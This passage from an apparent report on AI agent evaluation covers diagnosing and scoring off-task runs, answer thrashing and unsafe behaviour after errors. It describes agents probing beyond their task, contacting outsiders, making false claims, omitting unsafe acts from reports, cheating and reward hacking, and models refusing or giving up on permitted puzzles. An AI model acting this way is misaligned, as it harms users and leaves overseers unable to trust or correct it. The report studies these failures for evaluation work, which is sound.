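Restarting at an early, irrelevant message also has the model redo every later decision, so the outcome may improve even though the early message did no harm. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still clearly changes the outcome, and calls this the point of commitment. The method found the right step in an artificial three-step process with a known cause, but Shah did not validate it on real agent failures.

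### Changing the server

Running the same prefix on another server tests for a serving fault. The prefix must end before the first off-task token, so that the second server doesn't continue the off-task text.

A different answer on the second server proves little by itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across them. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the two answers diverged from there. More precise arithmetic almost eliminated these differences.

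Evaluators should compare off-task rates between servers. If the model leaves the task in 40 of 50 replays on the original server and in none of 50 on another, a serving fault is very likely. A result of 5 against 0 is much weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Equal rates make a fault in one machine less likely, but they don't rule out a bug in software that both machines use.

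### Editing the history

If the server makes no difference, the next step is to correct errors in the history and leave the rest unchanged. A large fall in the off-task rate would suggest that context contamination is a cause, as in the experiments on self-conditioning. If the rate stays the same, those errors probably weren't necessary for the breakdown.

Correcting the history does not undo what the agent did to its environment. If an agent has deleted a file and the evaluator removes the deletion from the history, the history will imply that the missing file still exists. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE* (2026), in which coding agents working through a series of bugs fixed 58.9% when each bug came with a clean copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier attempts. An evaluator may therefore need to test the session with only the history corrected, with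 only the files repaired, and with both.

Another edit keeps a false statement but changes its apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) that moved wrong claims, unchanged, from the model's own reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If relabelling an error also prevented an off-task output, the model's tendency to trust its own earlier text would be part of the explanation.

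The evaluator can then test two versions of the context, one with some messages deleted and one with the same messages replaced by harmless text of equal length. If the off-task output disappears only in the shorter version, length is the likely cause. If it disappears in both, the content of those messages is the probable cause. Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar replacement in a repeated cooperation game. Filling most of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4% without shortening the history.

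When off-task output follows a compaction, restoring text is a better test than removing it. If the agent returns to its task once its original instructions are back in the context, losing them probably caused the off-task output.

Inserting a neutral message, such as "Message received", tests whether an interruption alone can end a loop. If it ends loops as often as a message correcting the agent's mistake, the correction's content had little effect. REFLECT, a 2026 method for finding the causes of agent failures, uses a similar placebo, but it runs the real repair at temperature 0 and the placebo at 0.2, so any difference between them could be partly due to temperature.

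### Letting another model continue

The last test is to give the same prefix to a different model. If the second model also goes off task, the context is probably enough to cause the problem. If it works normally, something about the first model contributed to the failure.

Pipis and colleagues did this with OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher, QwQ-32B. They cut off the student's work on the letter-pairing problem just before its final loop and generated five continuations from each model at temperature 0. All five of the student's continuations looped. The teacher produced two distinct texts across its five continuations, and neither looped. One reached the right answer, and the other missed a case but made substantial progress.

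The researchers also had the teacher continue the student's work on the divisibility-by-22 problem from two points. From the student's first contradiction, the teacher found the mistake and reached the correct answer in all five continuations. The student repeated the error two or three more times before noticing it, and later got stuck. All five of the teacher's continuations from the student's final loop also looped.

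They then sampled 50 continuations per model at higher temperatures and used GPT-5 to judge which ones made progress. Progress meant finding a key idea, correcting the mistake or completing the count, depending on the starting point.

| Starting point | Temperature | Student made progress | Teacher made progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Letter pairs, before the final loop | 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
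| Letter pairs, before the final loop | 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Divisibility, at the first contradiction | 0.7 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Divisibility, at the first contradiction | 1.0 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Divisibility, at the final loop | 0.7 | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Divisibility, at the final loop | 1.0 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

At the earlier points, the student's text clearly left a way forward that the student rarely took, so its own weaknesses must be part of the cause. At the final loop, the text could cause looping even in a model that seldom loops on its own. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the teacher may have picked up the student's confusion from the context, but they also consider that it may have learned a similar flaw in training. Removing the student's earlier confusion from the text before the teacher takes over would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment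 covers only two problems and one pair of models.

### A worked diagnosis

Evaluators rarely have one decisive clue, but Bayes' rule can combine several. In its odds form, for a serving fault, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | serving fault) / P(evidence | other cause)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much better a serving fault explains the evidence than the alternatives do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

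Suppose an agent working in English suddenly writes a burst of Thai characters. If one in ten sudden off-task outputs comes from a serving fault, the initial odds of a fault are 1 to 9. If 30% of the outputs caused by serving faults contain a burst of foreign script, compared with 5% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 6. The burst therefore raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%, which makes a serving fault much more likely than before but still less likely than not.

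Within an hour, three other sessions produce similar bursts, and according to the log, all four sessions ran on the same one of 20 servers. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all three new bursts would occur on that server if it were faulty. If the cause lay elsewhere and the sessions were spread at random, the chance would be (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. The likelihood ratio would be 7,200, which would raise the odds of a serving fault to 4,800 to 1.

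That calculation gives too high a probability because the sessions may not have been assigned to servers at random. A scheduler might have sent every session of one multilingual test to the same server, and the test itself could have caused the bursts. If the evaluator assigns a 10% chance to an arrangement like this, the likelihood ratio drops from 7,200 to about 9. The odds are then about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Checking which tasks the four sessions were running could therefore be more informative than finding a fifth burst.

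The evaluator next replays the original prefix on the suspect server and on another one. Suppose the two servers' outputs would clearly differ 80% of the time if there was a serving fault and 1% of the time if there wasn't. A clear difference would raise the probability of a fault to 99.8%. No clear difference would lower it only to 55%, because engineers might have repaired the server since the original run.

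### When a faithful replay is no longer possible

Providers update their models and serving software, sometimes without changing the name that users see. A replay a month later may therefore test a different system, and an off-task output may fail to recur for many reasons. Evaluators can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed version of the model and replaying suspicious runs soon. They can also replay some normal runs. If those have changed too, the system has probably changed.

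Many providers also hide some or all of the model's reasoning. If that reasoning was part of the original context, outsiders can't edit it, pass it to another model or check whether it contained the first mistake. They may still be able to replay the run through the provider's own service, but they will learn less about the cause.

Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a supplier, aren't safe to repeat in a replay, so evaluators have to substitute simulated tools. Shah's demonstrations do this and exclude real tools with side effects.

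### Can the model explain its own lapse?

Recent studies give little reason to rely on a model's own explanation of why it went off task. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The average correlation between the predictions and the models' actual behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.19 when the models could read a record of their own past behaviour, but an outside model that read the same record reached 0.28. The models also described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general.

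These were predictions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) comes closer to showing how models explain a past mistake. Six frontier models tried to match written answers to the ages of their writers, then learned the correct matches and explained their reasoning. They blamed the texts or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The study treats their explanations as plausible writing rather than evidence of how they reached their judgements. If a model accepted blame just as readily for a server error, its acceptance would be useless for diagnosis, but the study did not test this.

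*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes an experiment that more closely resembles a serving fault. The researchers forced an unrelated word into a model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But when the researchers also inserted the word's internal representation into the model's earlier activity, Claude Opus 4.1 often answered that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it.

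The same insertion made after the forced word did not have this effect, so models seem to have some access to their earlier internal states. Evaluators still can't rely on that access. A fault that changed only the selected token might leave the model able to disown the result, but one that corrupted its internal calculations might lead it to defend the result with an invented motive.

Some evidence also supports self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour more accurately after reading its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. That study concerned ordinary decisions, where a model may well be able to state the considerations it used. A model has no comparable way to detect that a server dropped a token or that the scaffold deleted its instructions.

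An evaluator can still use a model's explanation to choose what to test. If the explanation is that the agent stopped because a file was missing, the evaluator can restore the file and replay the run. It is best to ask for the explanation in a copy of the session, because in the original the question and answer would become part of the context for everything that follows.

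## Do these outputs hide what a model can do?

After finding the derailed runs and investigating their cause, evaluators still have to decide how to score them. The right choice depends on which runs derail and what the score is for.

### What refusals did to one set of scores

In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity case study, the headline score was the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55%, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

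The transcripts gave reasons to doubt some of these scores. B4 refused in at least 30% of its attempts. The Institute called these refusals a serious fault in the results because it could not comment on B4's ability to solve puzzles the model had never tried.

Other models started work and then stopped. On ten puzzles that no model solved, B1, B2 and B3 declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20–60% of their messages. Fewer than 75% of their messages contained a tool call, so the scaffold kept inserting an automatic "continue" message. The Institute suspects that the "continue" messages cluttered the context and lowered performance further, but it did not rerun the puzzles without them.

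These problems undermine claims that a model can't do something, but the puzzles B4 solved still count as successes. The problems also complicate comparisons between models. If newer models refuse and resign less often, some of their higher score may come from staying on task rather than from greater skill at hacking.

The newest models, A4 and B5, hardly ever triggered the scanners for refusal and resignation. But a keyword search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's transcripts and a standard refusal in 10%, so B5's 55% may also be too low. The scanners may have found fewer cases than the keyword search because they covered only a sample of the transcripts. All nine models date from May 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

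Refusals lower an "at least once" score more when they cluster on particular puzzles. Suppose B4 refused a random 30% of its attempts and could solve a puzzle half the time when it tried. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall only from 99.9% to 98.7%. If it could solve the puzzle one time in ten, the chance would fall from 65% to 52%. But if it refused all ten attempts at 30% of the puzzles, it would score nothing on those puzzles, however easy they were. B4's refusals probably did cluster, because it almost never used its ordinary programming tools on seven of the ten unsolved puzzles.

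### Spurious and real failures

METR (2024) published guidance on which failures evaluators should correct so that a score represents what a model could do after a moderate amount of elicitation, which is extra work on prompts, tools and training. The guidance divides failures into three categories. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Real failures have no obvious fix. Trade-offs have an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause problems on another.

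| What happens | METR's category |
|---|---|
| The agent refuses on ethical grounds | Spurious |
| The agent gives up with plenty of its token budget left | Spurious |
| The agent abandons the task for a particular kind of goal | Spurious |
| The scaffold cuts off the task instructions | Spurious |
| The agent gets distracted or forgets the goal | Real |
| The agent struggles to use information from earlier in the context | Real |
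| The agent gives up on an approach too easily | Trade-off |
| The agent pursues an unpromising strategy for too long | Trade-off |

Off-task outputs can fall into any of these categories. In a transcript, an agent that abandons the task may look the same as one that forgets the goal, although METR counts the first failure as spurious and the second as real. To tell them apart, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct the failure, whether a model could learn to identify it, and whether it recurs mostly in the same direction.

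B4's refusals clearly pass this test, but Claude's single switch to looking at the Yellowstone photographs doesn't, because nobody knows whether it would happen again. The vending-machine breakdowns are harder to classify, since most began with the same mistake about a delivery but then unfolded very differently. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories work in practice.

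Under the guidance, evaluators can fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch the failure and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures in the score. They must not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in order to lower the total, because a developer could otherwise make a dangerous model look weak.

Rerunning off-task attempts protects against scores that are too low, but it can also make them too high. If evaluators reran every failed attempt once, a model with a 50% success rate would score 75% without any improvement. They can limit this by deciding in advance what counts as going off task and applying the rule without looking at the score. A run that went off task and still passed would then need a rerun too.

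### How METR handles broken runs

METR's main measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an agent should complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try the agent on a small development set and adjust the scaffold to remove spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, for about 1,000 runs in all. They restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, they check whether the model had enough tokens, and reviewers rescore runs in which it cheated.

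METR doesn't list going off task as a reason to restart a run, so a test-set run that goes off task without a technical fault presumably counts as a failure.

Faulty tasks can noticeably change a model's measured time horizon. When METR left out seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR found these tasks by reading only failed runs, which it called "a highly biased procedure" because it would miss faults that help a model.

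METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or opportunities to cheat. METR also moved its evaluations to different software. On the same set of tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new. GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly better with the old software, while the other three models in the comparison showed no clear difference. Scores therefore depend partly on the software used to run the evaluation, even when nothing is obviously broken.

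### Three scores from the same 100 runs

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed, 30 fail without derailing and 20 derail. If evaluators count the derailed runs as failures, the score is 50%. If they exclude those runs, the score is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If no runs had derailed, the score could have been anywhere from 50%, if all 20 had failed, to 70%, if all 20 had succeeded.

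In general, with s successes and d derailed runs out of n, the possible range is

s / n to (s + d) / n

The width of this range is d / n, the derailment rate, so extra runs don't narrow it if the same share of them derails. They reduce only the ordinary sampling error, which here extends the range by about 10 percentage points at the lower end and 9 at the upper. A cautious evaluator would therefore report roughly 40% to 79%.

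The 62.5% figure is correct only if the derailed runs would have succeeded as often as the others did, which would mean 12.5 successes out of 20.

### Why exclusion misleads

That assumption is doubtful because hard tasks often cause more runs to go off task, as the experiments on repetition loops showed. Suppose 50 of the 100 attempts were at easy tasks and 50 at hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All |
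|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary failures | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Derailed runs | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Score without derailed runs | 83.3% | 31.3% | 62.5% |

Excluding the derailed runs leaves 48 attempts at easy tasks but only 32 at hard ones, which makes the test easier. Restoring equal weight to easy and hard tasks lowers the score to 57.3%. A model that derailed on every hard task would be scored only on the easy ones.

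Even 57.3% may be too high. Within the hard tasks, the agent may have derailed in runs where it was already stuck, and those would rarely have succeeded anyway. Reweighting can't correct for this, but replaying the runs from just before they derailed could, because it would show how often the agent succeeds when it stays on task from that point.

Khanal and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried out their benchmark. Three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks but before the long ones, and the missing runs inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Although the quota caused this rather than the models' behaviour, it affected the score in the same way as excluding derailed runs from the hardest tasks.

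The choice of scoring rule can greatly change an evaluation's result. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding the runs left no data for several informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Although cheating is different from off-task output, evaluators would face the same choice if a model went off task during the longest tasks.

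### Is staying on task part of the ability?

On one view, a derailment hides a skill that better elicitation would reveal. This matters most when evaluators want an upper bound on how dangerous a model could be. METR points out in its guidance that someone who stole a model could fine-tune it, and that it is hard to rule out a better prompt or scaffold. Attackers could also try again. If a model succeeds in half of its runs, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, so occasional derailments would mostly just delay an attacker. An evaluator who treated derailed runs as proof of inability would underestimate the danger.

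On the opposing view, staying on task is part of the ability. Removing the breakdowns from the vending-machine scores would remove most of what that test measured. Khanal and colleagues make a similar case for agents at work, which have to succeed consistently across thousands of runs. For a company that hires out such an agent, the relevant figure is the 50%, not the 62.5%, because its customers also receive the derailed runs.

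Both views can be taken too far. If evaluators can blame any failure on poor elicitation, no result could show that a model lacks a skill. But they can test whether a derailment hid a skill by fixing the fault and running the task again. Conversely, if a model goes off task because the scaffold deleted its instructions, it is fair to count the run as a failure of the whole agent, but the run doesn't show that the model is bad at staying on task.

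The two views mostly answer different questions, and evaluators can report a figure for each.

| Question | Treatment of derailed runs | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| How often does this agent finish the job as it stands? | Failures | 50% |
| How well would it do if derailed runs went like the others? | Excluded | 62.5% |
| How much could derailments be hiding at most? | Successes | 70% |

The 70% upper bound accounts only for successes that these derailments could hide. Better elicitation might also turn some of the 30 ordinary failures into successes, so an assessment of danger can't rely on that bound alone. None of these figures accounts for a model that deliberately underperforms.

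The most generous score is a fair measure of danger only when an attacker can tolerate failed attempts and recognise a successful one. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can discard any number of derailed runs, but one bizarre email might expose an AI system trying to survive on its own while hiding from the police. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR expected this kind of activity to require considerable robustness and reliability, and it treated unreliability as one reason to think the risk was low.

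### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated attempts at the same task make it possible to measure both kinds of success. The rate of at least one success in k attempts is pass@k, and the rate of success in all k attempts is pass^k. If every attempt has the same independent probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Derailments affect these rates very differently. Suppose the agent that succeeds in 50% of its runs would succeed in 62.5% without derailments.

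| | At least once in 5 attempts | All 5 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| With derailments, p = 0.5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Without derailments, p = 0.625 | 99.3% | 9.5% |

The rate at which a model succeeds on every attempt triples when the derailments disappear, but an evaluator who reports only the chance of at least one success would hardly notice them.

The average success rate, p, doesn't determine pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. Pass^k equals p^k if every task has the same probability of success, but it equals p if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test of retail customer-service tasks, on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts but in all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the rate for all eight would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o evidently handled some tasks very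 reliably and was erratic on others. METR found a similar mixture with GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

The gap remains even in recent models on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. On the groups, they scored 100% when the scoring allowed retries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

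Derailments in long sessions can't have caused this gap, because every question was a single exchange without tools. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the gap is probably larger than it would be on randomly chosen easy questions. Still, the result shows that a model can have an ability and use it only some of the time, even in a very short context. An agent's inconsistent results over a long run are therefore not enough to show that the run's length caused them.

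A few broken runs matter more when the required success rate is higher. METR (2026) doesn't report a 99% time horizon because, if 2% of tasks were faulty, every model's success rate would level off at 98% and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. A server fault that derailed 2% of runs regardless of length would have the same effect, but it would make little difference to a 50% horizon.

### When do runs derail?

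None of these scores reflects when a run derailed. A 14% derailment rate could mean that one run in seven fails at the start, or that most runs begin to break down after several hundred messages. The rate also depends on how long the runs last. An agent that finishes quickly has fewer chances to derail than one still working at message 500, even if both are equally likely to derail at each message.

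Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients leave a study before it ends, and they solve it with survival analysis. In an evaluation, the event of interest is derailment. A run that finishes or reaches a token limit while still on task is censored, which means that it counts as on task until it ends and then leaves the calculation. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs that would still be on task after step t is

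S(t) = Π_(i≤t) (1 − d_i / n_i)

where n_i is the number of runs still in progress and on task just before step i, and d_i is the number that derail at that step. The ratio d_i / n_i estimates the hazard, the risk of derailing at a step for a run that has got that far.

Suppose that 4 of 100 runs derail during the first 100 messages, 46 finish at message 100, and 10 of the remaining 50 derail during the next 100 messages. The overall derailment rate is 14%, but the risk of derailing rises from 4% in the first 100 messages to 20% in the next 100. The estimated share of runs still on task after 200 messages is 0.96 × 0.80, or 76.8%, so a run that needs 200 messages has about a 23% chance of derailing.

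Treating unfinished runs as failures would give a different wrong answer. METR does this when it plots performance against tokens used, which makes sense for measuring what an agent can achieve within a budget. But in a count of derailments, it would group agents that were still making progress with agents that had gone off task, such as one writing to the FBI.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) calculates the estimate's margin of error with Greenwood's formula, which depends on how many runs are left at each step. For the 100 runs above, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 88% after 200 messages.

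Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used this approach on 84,540 runs of eight models. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, the model replied either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", and eating ended the run.

About 17% of runs ended early. Around 6% of the agents ate the marshmallow at the first step, while the average risk at each later step was about 0.7%, so a single rate would hide the early peak. The paper also reports that the median early ending came at about step 17. This can't be right, because runs would then have lasted more than 17 steps on average, and the reported average is 16.5.

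The models gave in at different points. The risk stayed low throughout for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and fell mostly in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked early and rose again after step 14. Two models with the same overall rate could therefore need different remedies, such as clearer instructions for an early peak or a fresh context for a late one.

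Bogdanov and colleagues also estimated how the test conditions changed the risk, using the model

ln[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α_t + X·β

where h(t) is the hazard at step t, α_t is the baseline for that step, X describes the conditions and β measures their effects. Telling the model to play a child multiplied the odds of eating at any given step by 8.65, compared with playing an adult. Requiring it to question itself before deciding raised the odds by 10%. An evaluator could use the same equation to test whether compactions or a particular server raise the risk of derailment after allowing for the length of the run.

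The study demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how often agents derail. Eating the marshmallow was a permitted choice, and most of the models were small or old. Every run that didn't end early stopped at the same step, so a simple count of the remaining runs would have given the same curve. The method is more useful in ordinary agent evaluations, where runs finish at many different points.

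In the cybersecurity study, a run ended as soon as the model solved the puzzle, so the long transcripts came mostly from puzzles the model couldn't solve. If hard puzzles derail more runs, the hazard of derailing will appear to rise with length even if it stays constant on every puzzle. Kaplan–Meier estimates are reliable only if runs that finish would have been as likely to derail later as runs that continue, which is doubtful here. Evaluators can reduce the problem by comparing runs on the same task, or at least on tasks of similar difficulty.

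## Do these outputs reveal or hide what a model is disposed to do?

Answer thrashing is a behaviour in which a model works out one answer to a problem but keeps writing another. Anthropic named it in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the published example, the model had to find the area S of a triangle. It correctly reached −S/2 = −12, which gives S = 24, but repeatedly wrote that the area was 48. It flagged the mistake each time, in increasingly agitated language: "AAGGH. I keep writing 48." It then wrote that a demon had possessed it, and finally submitted 48.

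An evaluator measuring mathematical ability can mark an abrupt off-task answer wrong and move on, but one measuring dispositions has to decide whether the answer shows a lasting tendency and, if so, what that tendency is.

### How training produced the wrong answer

Many cases of thrashing seem to have started with an error in the training data. The answer key for the triangle problem gave 48 instead of the correct 24, so Opus 4.6 earned more reward for writing 48 during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely even when the model's reasoning contradicts them. The model apparently learned to answer 48, while its general skill in algebra still led it to 24.

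Anthropic found signs of the memorised answer inside the model using an attribution graph, which maps how parts of a model's internal activity contribute to an output. It traced the answer to a feature, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can link to a concept. This feature makes the model more likely to write "48", and it was already active during the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything.

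In April, Anthropic broadened the explanation in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. That model also thrashed over text such as variable names in code, so memorised sequences in general, not only wrong answer keys, may cause the behaviour. Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for the older model. Mythos Preview usually recovered, but it occasionally gave up and returned something empty, such as a list with no items.

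Anthropic did not see this kind of distress when people used Opus 4.6 in ordinary trials, and it expects thrashing to be rare outside training.

### Distress or learned language?

A feature that Anthropic associates with panic and anxiety was active during the thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that the feature was active without expressed distress in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, around 15 times the implied rate of thrashing, so its activity is not specific to thrashing. A frustration feature was also active in some cases. The same feature was active when Opus 4.6 tried to solve an integral and every approach ended in I = I, although the model described this result as "amazing".

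Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 cases of thrashing. Representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer and stayed high until it recovered. Representations of "calm" and "content" fell and stayed low over the same period.

These measurements show that the model's internal activity consistently corresponds to the distress expressed in its outputs. They can't show that the model feels anything, because a model also needs a representation of outrage to write about an outraged person, and text like "AAGGH" should activate that representation whether or not the model has experiences.

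The case for taking welfare seriously is based on what happens during thrashing, when a memorised answer overrides a correct calculation. In an interview before release, one instance of Opus 4.6 described the model's computation as "being overridden by something external to its reasoning" and called this a candidate for genuinely bad experience. That description fits what Anthropic found. Anthropic is unsure whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude at all, but considers thrashing more concerning than the model's tendency to avoid tedious tasks.

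On the other reading, the model has learned how people write when they keep making the same slip, and it continues the text in that style. This explains the capital letters and the mention of a demon without assuming that the model suffers. It explains less well why the panic feature was active in reasoning that expressed no distress, although the feature may simply respond to being stuck.

What the model says about itself can't settle this question. Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed, so those instances may have been repeating the card's account. When Anthropic looked for the training data behind Mythos Preview's hedged remarks about its experience, it often found material about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over consciousness.

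Training may also have shaped the written distress directly. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos's written chains of thought (CoT) to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6. Rewarding a model partly for its reasoning may change the reasoning it writes, which could have made such outbursts more or less common.

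Emotion features may still help explain behaviour. In one test of Mythos Preview, a tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. Its "frustrated" representation peaked early, while "desperate" built up gradually. In some other runs, "desperate" or similar representations rose before reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to score well. If suppressing those representations made reward hacking rarer, they would be part of its cause, whether or not the model experiences emotions.

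### Unsafe acts after harmless errors

An agent that meets a harmless error can also do something unsafe while trying to finish the task. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, measured how often this happens. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file, and simulated one of seven ordinary errors, such as a missing file or web page. They also ran each job without the error for comparison. A language model checked the records for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, including contacting outsiders without permission and making false claims to the user.

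The researchers call such behaviour an "accidental meltdown" when it follows a harmless error and nobody is attacking the agent. Many of these agents were working coherently, unlike the vending-machine agents during their meltdowns.

Unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity occurred in 164 of 208 combinations of model, scaffold and behaviour. The paper also gives a count of 173 out of 221, which apparently includes a small pilot with Claude Code. A single run is enough to count a combination, so these figures show how widespread the behaviours were but don't measure how often they occurred. The rate per run was 65% (1,297 of the 2,000 runs with errors). Agents left about half of the unsafe behaviours out of their final reports, including 41% of those carried out successfully.

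The errors clearly made a large difference. Agents took 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 when they met an error, compared with 0.41 in successful runs without one. The 65% rate is less certain because it depends on the mix of errors and on the model that labelled the runs. More than half of GPT-5's runs with errors involved a missing web page. A second model reviewed 150 of the runs that the first had flagged as unsafe and agreed on 82% of them. If 82% of all flagged runs were unsafe, the rate would be about 53%, plus any unsafe runs that the first model missed.

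A model can leave something out of a report without trying to conceal it. GPT-5 reported 86% of its unsafe behaviours in the Codex scaffold but only 54% in the Magentic-One scaffold. If the omissions came only from the model's disposition to conceal, the reporting rate should not vary this much between scaffolds.

### Confusion or persistence?

Most of the evidence suggests that agents behaved unsafely because they kept trying to finish the task. Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than those without it. In GPT-5's runs, agents attempted between 74% and 98% of the unsafe acts they had planned, depending on the scaffold. Five of the 13 behaviours became more common as OpenAI's models became more capable, which would be surprising if confusion were the main cause. Extra reasoning did not reduce the rate of unsafe behaviour. Jha and colleagues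 conclude that developers have optimised agents to be helpful and finish tasks without sufficiently limiting how they recover from errors.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and reported that the behaviour served the user's task rather than an independent goal. This rate is much lower than the one in *Agent Meltdowns*, but the two results don't conflict, because Jha and colleagues put an obstacle in every run.

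In some runs, the agent kept pursuing its task but misunderstood what it was working on. One agent received an ordinary web page instead of the dataset it was looking for. It analysed the page's code as if it were the data, then reported meaningless findings as a success.

The scaffold can contribute to a model's persistence. In the Claude Code pilot, one agent met an error, stopped and recorded what it had found. An automatic message then told it to continue towards its goal, and it acted unsafely only after that. The dataset it was looking for had never existed. Replaying the run without the automatic message would show whether the model would have stopped there.

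The same model behaved very differently in different scaffolds. After a missing-page error, GPT-5 probed the web well beyond its task in 83 of 120 runs in one scaffold, 49 in a second, 18 in a third and none in a fourth. These rates therefore describe the model and scaffold together, and reporting any one of them as GPT-5's disposition would be claiming too much.

### What makes a behaviour a disposition?

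A behaviour is good evidence of a disposition if it recurs across replays, wordings and contexts. Replays of a single saved context are not enough. If an agent makes a threat in 48 of 50 replays from one message but in none of 200 runs with other wordings, the evaluator has learned how the model responds to that context, but little about its general tendencies.

Evaluators also have to ask whether a recurring behaviour serves an aim, since recurrence alone doesn't show this. A behaviour that serves an aim should change when the situation does. If an agent is contacting strangers to obtain a file, it should stop once it has the file, and it may try something else if it can't send messages. An agent that has fallen into a repetitive pattern may keep trying to contact people in both cases.

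By this test, the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* are disposed to keep going when something blocks their task. They behaved unsafely across repeated runs, all seven errors and different scaffolds. Rephrasing the request made little difference to how often they did so. Much of this behaviour served the user's task, so the results are weak evidence of harmful intent.

Answer thrashing looks more like a habit. It can recur whenever the model is given the memorised problem, but writing 48 works against the model's attempt to give the right answer. Training rewarded the answer 48, although nothing in the published reasoning suggests that the model was trying to get the reward.

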